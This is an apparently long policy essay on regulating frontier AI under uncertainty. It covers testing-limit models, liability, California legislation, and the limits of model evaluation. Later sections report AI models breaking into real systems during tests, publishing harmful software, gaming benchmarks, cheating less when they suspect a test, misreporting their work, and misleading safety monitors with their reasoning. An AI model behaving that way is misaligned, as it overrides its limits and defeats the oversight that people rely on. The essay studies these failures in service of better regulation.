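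The model covers two periods. A developer has a new AI system that it could sell to any number of the *N* people in a population. Each user gets a benefit worth *u*, and the developer charges exactly that. Each user also causes a total harm *H* to the population at large, for example because the system makes fraud easier. Nobody knows *H*. The regulator expects it to be *Eᴿ[H]*, and the developer is more optimistic and expects a lower value, *Eᴰ[H]*. The full model also includes harm to the users themselves and has the developer bear some of the wider harm, but the main result is the same.

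If *u* is at least *Eᴿ[H]*, the regulator wants everyone to have the system at once. Otherwise a general release looks like a loss, though a release to a few people may be worthwhile for what it teaches. A test on *μ* people yields information with probability

*π(μ) = (μ/κ)^α*

Here *κ* is the number of testers that makes information certain, and *α* lies between 0 and 1, so the first thousand testers teach more than the next thousand. If the test yields information, everyone sees it, and the regulator's estimate of the harm changes to *Ĥ*. The whole population should then get the system if *u* exceeds *Ĥ*, and nobody should if it does not. When both periods count equally, the regulator wants the *μ* that maximises

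*π(μ) · N · Eᴿ[max(u − Ĥ, 0)] − (Eᴿ[H] − u) · μ*

The first term is the expected value of the information, and the second is the expected harm from exposing people to the system during the test.

In a made-up example, the population is 1 million, the benefit is $10 a user, and the harm is either zero or $40 a user. The regulator thinks the two levels of harm are equally likely, so it expects a harm of $20 a user. The developer puts the chance of harm at one in ten, so it expects $4. Half a million testers would make information certain, *α* is ½, and any information settles the question for both sides. The regulator's best test then has 125,000 people. It costs $1.25 million in expected net harm and has a 50 per cent chance of settling the question, and that chance is worth $2.5 million.

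### Why a tax on expected harm fails

Without any law, the developer sells to everyone at once, because it pays for none of the harm. Economists' usual remedy is a tax equal to the harm. Suppose the regulator charges $20 a user in the first period and then, after the test, whatever harm the result implies. The developer now loses $10 on each tester, which is what society loses. But it chooses the size of the test to maximise

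*π(μ) · N · Eᴰ[max(u − Ĥ, 0)] − (Eᴿ[H] − u) · μ*

The developer's expectation replaces the regulator's in the first term, and nothing else changes. Because the developer is 90 per cent sure that the test will clear its system, it values information at $9 per member of the population, compared with the regulator's $5, and so enrols 405,000 people instead of 125,000.

A tax of $28 would bring this developer down to 125,000, but it would make a developer that shared the regulator's doubts enrol only about 39,000. The regulator therefore needs a different tax for each developer, which requires knowing what each one believes. Asking them does not help, because the optimistic developer can save $8 a user by pretending to have doubts.

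### Whether liability for actual harm does better

Liability seems to avoid this problem, because a court measures *H* only after the harm has happened. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this leads to the best outcome if the developer and society hold the same beliefs. If they don't, the developer's expected gain per user exceeds society's by

*Eᴿ[H] − Eᴰ[H]*

which is $16 in the example. The developer charges $10, expects to pay $4 in damages, and sells to all 1 million people immediately. The regulator no longer needs to know the developer's beliefs, but the outcome still depends on them.

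Liability does help after the harm becomes clear, because it would lead a developer to withdraw a system that it knew to be harmful but would otherwise keep selling. This works only if the evidence convinces the developer, and in the full model an optimistic developer may remain more optimistic than society even after a test.

The benefit also depends on the developer's ability to pay. If it can lose no more than its revenue from sales, it pays only $10 of a $40 harm. Even a developer that shared the regulator's doubts would then expect to pay $5 a user and keep $5, so it would release the system at once.

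### Test first, then decide

The remedy that Guerreiro and colleagues propose has two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or only a limited test. If it chooses a test, it sets a maximum number of testers, *L*:

*L = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))*, where *Λ = Eᴿ[max(u − Ĥ, 0)] / (Eᴿ[H] − u)*

If the formula gives more than *κ*, the limit is *κ*. The ratio *Λ* compares the value of information with the cost of exposing one more tester. In the second stage, the regulator uses what it has learned to decide whether to approve a general release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

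These formulas don't include the developer's belief, *Eᴰ*, because every developer in the model wants a larger test than the limit allows and so tests on exactly *L* people. A tax could achieve the same result only by taking all the revenue of any developer that tested on a different number, which amounts to the same rule.

The table gives the total net value over both periods, calculated from the example's figures. It assumes that the optimistic developer makes the choices the law leaves to it.

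| Law | People in first period | Value if the regulator's beliefs are right | Value if the developer's are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | −$20 million | $12 million |
| Liability for actual harm, paid in full | 1,000,000 | −$5 million | $15 million |
| Tax on expected harm | 405,000 | $0.45 million | $10.5 million |
| Limited test, then decision | 125,000 | $1.25 million | $5.25 million |

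The two-stage rule is best only when welfare is measured by the regulator's beliefs, as it is in the model. Compared with liability, the rule gains $6.25 million if the regulator is right and loses $9.75 million if the developer is right. The result is therefore useful to a regulator with good reason to trust its own estimate, but that reason has to come from outside the model. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well where developers know much more than regulators, the two sides broadly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment.

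Financial regulators already use limited tests of this kind, called sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. AI developers sometimes restrict a release voluntarily, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave limited access to its Claude Mythos model. In the theoretical model, though, an unregulated developer tests first only if it expects to bear enough of the harm.

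### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

A limited test is one response to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, because it reduces the harm from acting too early or waiting too long. But it needs a regulator that can set the limit and interpret the results, and most governments do not yet have one.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends an approach that requires less of the government at the start. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill. Under the report's "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies and independent experts then check these disclosures. The report also recommends protecting whistleblowers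 and collecting reports of harm, so that these policies produce evidence for later ones.

Developers know the most about their models, which is the argument both for trusting them and for holding them liable. The argument for verification rests on the record of industries that concealed what they knew. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, but in 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives.

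These cases also complicate the view that no one knows enough. In the tobacco and oil industries, somebody did know, and the companies wanted the public to believe that more research was needed. An outsider can't easily distinguish a company that is uncertain from one that is hiding a result. Real uncertainty calls for more testing, while concealment calls for access to the tests the company has already done.

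California put much of the approach into law in 2025 with SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the law "very light-touch" in its analysis for state legislators, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Critics say it relies more on trust than on verification. ARI, an American advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited, as Moses points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026).

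California also has no law setting a safety standard that a model must meet before release. The state can therefore learn from what companies disclose, but it cannot limit a release while evidence is still being gathered, as the regulator in the two-stage model can. The Carnegie Endowment's report on putting the approach into practice, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), defends SB 53 as a critical first step but says that more should follow. It recommends that California build up its testing capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

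### Rare harms, permanent harms and tests that escape

A limited test is good at finding common harms but can miss rare, severe ones. Suppose the harm in the example comes from a single kind of accident that costs $400 million and happens once in a billion uses. If 1 million people each use the system 100 times, the expected harm is $40 million, or $40 a user, so the system is not worth releasing. But 125,000 testers would use it only 12.5 million times, and the accident would not occur in almost 99 out of 100 such tests.

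In the model, everyone can tell when a test has taught them nothing, and the regulator then keeps the system off the market. In practice, a test that misses a rare danger gives the same result as a test of a safe product. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each launch would survive nine launches 39 per cent of the time.

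One reply is that regulators do not have to wait for harm to appear by chance. Experts can deliberately try to make a system fail, and simulations can explore conditions too dangerous to create. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. This reply applies better to dangers that people understand well enough to simulate than to those nobody has thought of.

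Some releases also cannot be reversed. Guerreiro and colleagues treat these as a special case, in which the regulator should allow a release only if the expected benefit already exceeds the expected harm. In the example, the regulator would have to refuse. This case applies to open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The developer could first offer the model on its own computers, where it can still switch the model off, and publish the weights later if the results are good.

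Finally, the test itself may cause the accident. In the model, harm during a test is proportional to the number of testers, but in 2026 several AI agents reached real systems during tests that involved no customers. Something similar happened in 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines connected to the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day.

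The test in the example has an expected net value of $1.25 million. A 1 in 800 chance of an escape costing $1 billion would reduce that value to zero. The case for testing first therefore depends on containment, and a regulator that orders a test also has to ask whether the developer can prevent an escape.

### Evidence as a reason for delay

A call for more evidence can also be a way to avoid acting. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies cast doubt on the science, then told governments to wait until the doubt was resolved. In 1965, a cancer doctor advised the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues compare his words with a similar argument that members of Congress made against SB 1047 in 2024.

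Waiting may not produce the evidence, because companies choose what to publish and researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the incident. Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should not demand strong evidence before passing rules meant to obtain it. They list 15 goals for such rules and find that the EU and six countries, including Britain and the United States, could all do more.

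California's experience supports both sides. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, test them for safety and undergo yearly outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Two years later, he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI and agents that had defeated companies' security. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of the bill.

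*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which go well beyond "trust but verify". The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards. It would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

A defender of waiting can say that California asked for evidence, got it and changed its position. But much of that evidence came from accidents. GovAI found that official reporting rules had played little part in bringing recent incidents to light, so little of the evidence can be credited to SB 53. While it waited, the state went two years without powers it now says it needs.

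California still does not have these powers. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027. As Moses explains, a Californian law usually takes effect the January after it passes, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent. On that timetable, the new powers would begin in January 2028, more than three years after the veto.

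## How well developers know their own models

Liability can lead a developer to weigh a model's risks in its decisions only if the developer knows what those risks are. Before release, a developer learns about a model mainly by testing it. To estimate risk from these tests, it has to bring out everything the model can do, be confident that the model would behave the same way outside the tests, and turn the results into a probability of harm. Developers can't yet do any of these reliably.

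### Tests set a minimum

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. A tester may give the model better tools, clearer instructions, more computing power or more attempts. A test result is only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails a task may be able to complete it with better elicitation.

If a model succeeds at a hard task once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries 10 times has a 99 per cent chance of seeing only failures, while a criminal who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power to produce each answer. Someone with a larger budget or better tools may therefore get more out of a model than its developer did.

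Testers can also run out of hard enough tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model had sometimes misread subtle instructions and had chosen poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

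Anthropic's biology tests of a later model, Mythos 5.2, had a similar weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the model's system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a release. There were two exercises with 16 participants each, and 13 participants in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams also had serious practical problems, which Anthropic linked to its products and tools, not necessarily to the model. Better equipped teams might have scored higher, but the test could not show by how much.

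### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can distort a result in either direction. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers, so its score overstated how well it could search.

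Outsiders found a different effect in Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two days after Fable 5.2's release, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported an experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. When a line was added to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent.

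If this holds more widely, a test that the model recognises could understate its cheating about fivefold. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. In the same benchmark, Fable 5.2 at first looked almost unbelievably honest, but peralice looked more closely and found that it had misreported what some of its solutions did.

Before the release, Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside a model, to judge whether the model's suspicion of being tested, known as evaluation awareness, had shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43 per cent of the records from Mythos 5.2's automated audit, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but cheema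 objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Developers can't easily guess whether a model will behave better or worse when it thinks it is being tested. Fable 5.2 cheated less when the instructions mentioned a test. But in Anthropic's simulations of hacking incidents, models took severely harmful actions only when their written reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Those tests may make a model look more dangerous than it would be in real use. A developer that assumed all its models behaved better in tests would correct some of its results in the wrong direction.

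### Four incidents that Anthropic missed

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the review began on 23 July and that by the next day staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

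That search missed some records. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

In all four incidents, the instructions told the model it had no internet access, but an error in the test's setup had left it connected. Anthropic was therefore mistaken about its test environment as well as its models. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and said the models had believed their targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

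The most serious case involved Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems then ran. Anthropic's researchers later took the evidence the model had seen during the incident and showed it to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1 per cent of them.

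In another experiment, the researchers replayed the moment before the model committed to the harmful plan and added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. Telling the model outright that the target was on the public internet did stop it from publishing the software by its original route. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

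Audits before release had found no sign of anything this severe. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic had made one version with exercises that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. It released the version without them, which had done slightly worse in alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake. In simulations it built after the incidents, the released model took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 39 per cent for the next worst model.

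Anthropic had a good deal of evidence about its model before the release, including a comparison between two versions, which no outsider could have made. But its tests could not show that the difference between those versions might matter.

### Looking inside a model

Interpretability research could in principle reveal a model's tendencies without relying on its behaviour in tests. To investigate the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic used one tool that translates a model's internal activity into paragraphs of text and another that compares the activity with single words. The paragraphs can contain fabrications, and the single words give too little detail to explain a decision. Anthropic treats agreement between the tools as meaningful evidence but finds the results can still be hard to interpret with confidence. In this case, the results "weakly" suggested that the model's statements did not always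 match its internal state.

The researchers put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because they had more experience interpreting them. But these methods work only if a model can identify its reasons for acting and reports them honestly. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether it might be doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13 per cent of its answers, and in 27 per cent when they described the answer as a private note.

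Written reasoning can mislead automatic monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection, and treated this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

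Training records did not explain the behaviour either. Anthropic found milder forms of biased reasoning in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's early training episodes and 2 per cent of its late ones. Since the rate did not rise, training does not seem to have rewarded the behaviour directly.

Biased reasoning has generally become less common across Anthropic's released models, and the company suspects changes to its training are responsible. But it has not found a definitive root cause, and it does not fully understand why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5.

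### No accepted way to calculate the risk

A developer who knew exactly how a model behaves in tests would still not know how likely it is to cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with nuclear power. In a 1975 American study of reactor safety, engineers started from a serious accident and worked back through the failures that could lead to it. They then gave each failure a probability and combined these to estimate the probability of the accident.

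This works when engineers can list the ways a system may fail. A frontier model does many kinds of work in open-ended settings, and its mistakes can look like correct answers. Jackson and colleagues point out that the European code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "state of the art" risk assessment methods but does not define them, and that experts have not agreed on what they are.

A made-up example shows why a good test does not solve this. Suppose that criminals try to use a model for a certain attack, and that the model can carry out 20 per cent of the attacks it agrees to attempt. The other figures are much less certain:

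| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 100 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 1% | 10% |
| Share the model can carry out, from testing | 20% | 20% |
| Share that meet a badly protected target | 1% | 10% |
| Expected successful attacks | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 5 years |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 even though the developer knows the model's ability exactly. More testing of that ability would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty is about what criminals and targets will do and how well safeguards will work.

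Jackson and colleagues compare two proposed improvements. The first is to write out detailed scenarios and estimate how likely and how severe each would be. The second is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events before it. New test results or incidents can update the whole calculation. The network makes the assumptions easier to examine, but much of it still depends on experts' estimates, and well-calibrated estimates are hard to get.

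Developers may fail to identify some of their models' risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the software around it. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a topic may have few known problems because researchers do not yet understand it well enough to describe them.

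Anthropic cannot convert the 82 per cent figure for Mythos 5 into a rate of severely harmful actions in ordinary use, because it does not know how often the conditions of its simulation occur there. It thinks such actions are unlikely in ordinary use. If the conditions occurred in one task in 10,000, the model would take a severely harmful action about 82 times in every million tasks, but if they occurred in one task in 10 million, it would do so about once in every 12 million. The automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the true rate under those conditions is probably lower than 82 per cent.

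In practice, companies rely on judgement. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, describes Anthropic's risk ratings as "a function of vibes" and complains that the company did not say what score would have put Mythos 5.2 over its next biology threshold. He still agrees that the model did not cross that threshold, and thinks most such decisions have been good.

### What developers get right

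Developers can often estimate their next model's general ability by extrapolating from past models, because general progress has been fairly predictable. METR could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities, but its results were consistent with an advance roughly on trend, as was a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. Even so, developers may be unable to say which dangerous tasks the next model will be able to do.

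Anthropic had also described milder forms of both the biased reasoning and the recklessness behind its incidents in earlier system cards. It knew there was a risk but underestimated how severe the misbehaviour could become, which is *h* in Shavell's terms.

Once a developer knows what to look for, it can learn faster than anyone else. Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to search. On 31 August, about a month after disclosing them, it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which described new safeguards, including monitors that halt a test if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. In an experiment that no regulator or victim could have run, Anthropic also went back to a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and trained it again with a wider range of exercises in respecting limits. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is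 better, the median score was 4 for the released model and 2 for the retrained one.

It is harder to show that developers find most problems first. The companies have reported many problems that nobody else had seen, but a count of known problems omits undiscovered ones and favours the party with the most records to search. Before July 2026, a count of Anthropic's known incidents would have included none of these four, so the company would have looked better informed than it was.

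### Care when nobody knows the risk

A developer that estimates risk poorly may respond to liability by taking too little care with a dangerous model and too much with a safe one. In the numerical example based on Shavell's model, a party whose guess is equally likely to be half or double the true harm loses $2.50 on average, more than the $1.50 that accurate private knowledge is worth. Such errors cause losses even if the developer is not biased towards optimism.

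A regulator that reads the same results has the same problem. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. If the benchmarks had missed an ability, METR would probably have missed it too. An agency that based a uniform standard on those scores would apply the developer's mistake to every company.

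Different evidence can help in assessing a model. METR assessed Mythos 5.2 with limited access and some information from Anthropic. METR (2026) refers readers to a later report, based on much more internal information, for its broader view of how far AI had automated research at the company. An outsider running its own tests may also find something the developer overlooked, as peralice did with Fable 5.2. This supports seeking independent evidence, which regulators do not automatically have.

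Some precautions depend much less on knowing the model. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. A company can check the connection without knowing whether its model is reckless. A regulator therefore needs to know little about a model to require isolation for dangerous tests, and because nearly every developer needs this precaution, a uniform rule would rarely impose it unnecessarily. The same reasoning applies to keeping records and being able to shut a model down, but not to deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, which depends on how risky the model is.

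A developer that faces liability might invest in better tests, unless it prefers not to know the results. But even a willing developer can only use testing methods that already exist.

### Scoring developers' forecasts

How much developers know is disputed, but it can be partly measured. Before each release, a developer could register with an independent body its probabilities for a list of precisely defined events, such as outsiders showing within six months that the model can do a task it failed in the developer's tests, or the model entering an unauthorised system. A regulator and outside experts could forecast the same events, and the independent body would later compare all the forecasts with what happened.

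A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each event's forecast probability and its outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better.

Suppose there are 100 possible events, of which 15 happen. The regulator cannot tell which are more likely, so it gives each a probability of 15 per cent. The developer knows its model well enough to pick out 20 that are more likely than the rest. Of those, 12 happen, compared with 3 of the other 80. The table shows the developer's score if its probabilities were about right, and if they were much too low.

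| Forecaster | Probability for the 20 events | Probability for the other 80 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 15% | 15% | 0.128 |
| Developer, about right | 60% | 4% | 0.077 |
| Developer, a third of those figures | 20% | 1.3% | 0.109 |
| Developer, a twelfth of those figures | 5% | 0.3% | 0.138 |

The developer whose probabilities are a third of the correct values still scores better than the regulator, because it knows which events are more likely. But it expected about 5 events and 15 happened. If it chose its precautions based on its own forecasts, it would take far too little care. The regulator should therefore look at the number of events each party expected as well as the score. Once this kind of error appears in the record, the regulator could also correct for it by multiplying the developer's next forecasts by three, which would give better estimates than either party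 had alone.

Published assessments are often too vague to score. METR was uncertain about Mythos 5.2 but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development, which could mean a 5 or a 30 per cent chance. Thresholds are also too vague when a company does not say in advance what result would cross them.

Scoring forecasts also requires finding out what happened. A forecast that no Claude model would break into a real system during a test would have looked correct in June 2026, although at least one model had already done so in January. The independent body would need access to companies' records and the right to revise old scores. Developers might also change their safeguards after making a forecast, so they would have to specify in the forecast which safeguards they assumed.

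Forecasts of the largest risks are the hardest to score. A developer that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year would probably see none for decades, even if the true chance were 1 in 1,000. Forecasts of smaller failures, such as escapes from test environments or monitors that miss harmful actions, could be scored much sooner. Those scores would show how well a developer understands its safeguards against catastrophe, but not whether it has thought of every way one could happen.

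## Whether commercial pressure distorts developers' risk judgments

A record of forecasts could show that a developer underestimates harm, but a developer can also take too little care when its forecasts are accurate. Some companies may know about a danger and ignore it because the harm will fall on other people. From outside, they look the same as companies that sincerely believe the danger is small.

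Suppose that fixing a flaw would delay a release by a month and cost $20 million in lost sales, while leaving it unfixed would cause $100 million of expected harm to strangers. A company that pays for none of the harm releases the model without the fix, whether it knows the true figure or wrongly puts the harm at $10 million. If the law makes companies pay for all the harm, the well-informed company fixes the flaw, because the fix costs less than the $100 million it would expect to pay. The mistaken company still releases the model unfixed, because it expects to pay only $10 million. In the example based on Shavell's model, developers lose the whole advantage of knowing their own risks once they underestimate the harm by about 40 per cent, and the mistaken company underestimates it by 90 per cent.

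A court could correct for a known bias by multiplying the damages. With tenfold damages, the mistaken company would expect to pay the correct $100 million, but the well-informed company would act as if the harm were $1 billion. The court would therefore have to know which kind of company it faced.

### How pressure could change a judgement

Testing usually comes last, so if training overruns and the release date stays the same, there is less time to test. Suppose a fault appears once in every 1,000 runs. A test of 3,000 runs has a 5 per cent chance of missing it, and cutting the test to 300 runs raises that chance to 74 per cent. Finding nothing in the shorter test should therefore leave the company much less sure of the model, and staff misjudge the risk if they treat both results as equally reassuring.

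A rival's launch makes each week of delay more expensive, which tempts a company to ignore a risk it understands. Owning shares can affect what employees believe as well as what they do. A researcher with $5 million in company stock has a personal reason to hope that an alarming result is an error, and she can act on that hope without being dishonest. Suppose a test is right 80 per cent of the time. Her team accepts every reassuring result but repeats the test once after an alarming one, which looks like extra care, and goes by the second result. The team will then clear a dangerous model 36 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if it ran the test only once.

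Competition can also favor people who are optimistic about risk. Those who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build seldom found companies to build it, and some who lose confidence leave. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) describes the resignation of Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI more capable than people. Leike said product pressure had taken priority over safety, but OpenAI disputed this.

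This selection can produce a large error even if no individual is biased. Suppose several teams independently estimate the harm from a system, and two-thirds of such estimates fall between half and double the true figure. The team with the lowest estimate is the most likely to build it. That estimate is typically about 57 per cent of the true harm with three teams, 46 per cent with five, and 35 per cent with ten. The effect is weaker if the teams read the same research and make the same mistakes, as AI companies probably do to some extent.

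### Shorter tests and looser promises

The best-known evidence of deadline pressure is a *Financial Times* story from April 2025. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the story reported that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023 but gave testers only days to evaluate o3. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the story relied on eight people familiar with the work. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless".

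OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The number of days spent on testing is a poor measure of how much testing was done, since a computer can now run in an afternoon what once took weeks. But The Decoder also reports that OpenAI had promised to test for misuse with specially trained versions of its models, which can reveal abilities that ordinary tests miss, and had done so only for older, less capable models. Automation does not explain that change. Staff also tested unfinished versions, which OpenAI said were nearly identical to the final ones.

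*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Finishing the tests early would gain the company nothing, so its managers would have less reason to cut them short. The rule would work equally well whether companies ignore risks or misjudge them, though it would also delay safe models.

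Some companies' safety policies take competition into account. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would make that last judgement itself, even though it would want to compete with the other developer.

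A developer might be right that dropping a safeguard would add little harm once a rival has dropped its own. Suppose that two developers' filters together stop 1,000 frauds a year, 900 by criminals who would use either model and 100 by criminals who would use only the second developer's. If the first developer drops its filter, 900 frauds go ahead. If the second then drops its own, only 100 more do, but victims are left with no protection from either filter. Liability could prevent this if each developer had to pay for every fraud committed with its model, including those that criminals could have committed with a rival's.

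Voss reports that in February 2026 Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safeguards to its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, cited competitive pressure and the need for flexibility. He thereby acknowledged that competition affected the company's promises, but his statement is not evidence that Anthropic had changed its mind about the danger.

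### A threshold of two

A company that writes its own thresholds can change them as its models get close. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Companies can have good reasons to revise thresholds, since a test that every new model passes no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. After a revision, a company could report for a time whether its models had crossed the old threshold as well as the new one, so that outsiders could tell whether the new one was better or just more convenient.

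The updated threshold for AI research shows how much can depend on a company's reading of uncertain evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a model crosses the threshold when capabilities advance twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its best estimate just below 2 and said that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly have passed 2 already.

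METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out most of the uncertainty, and this omission favored the company.

The evidence could hardly support a firm answer either way. Using benchmark scores up to October, METR estimated the acceleration at about 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 when accounting only for errors in the scores. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

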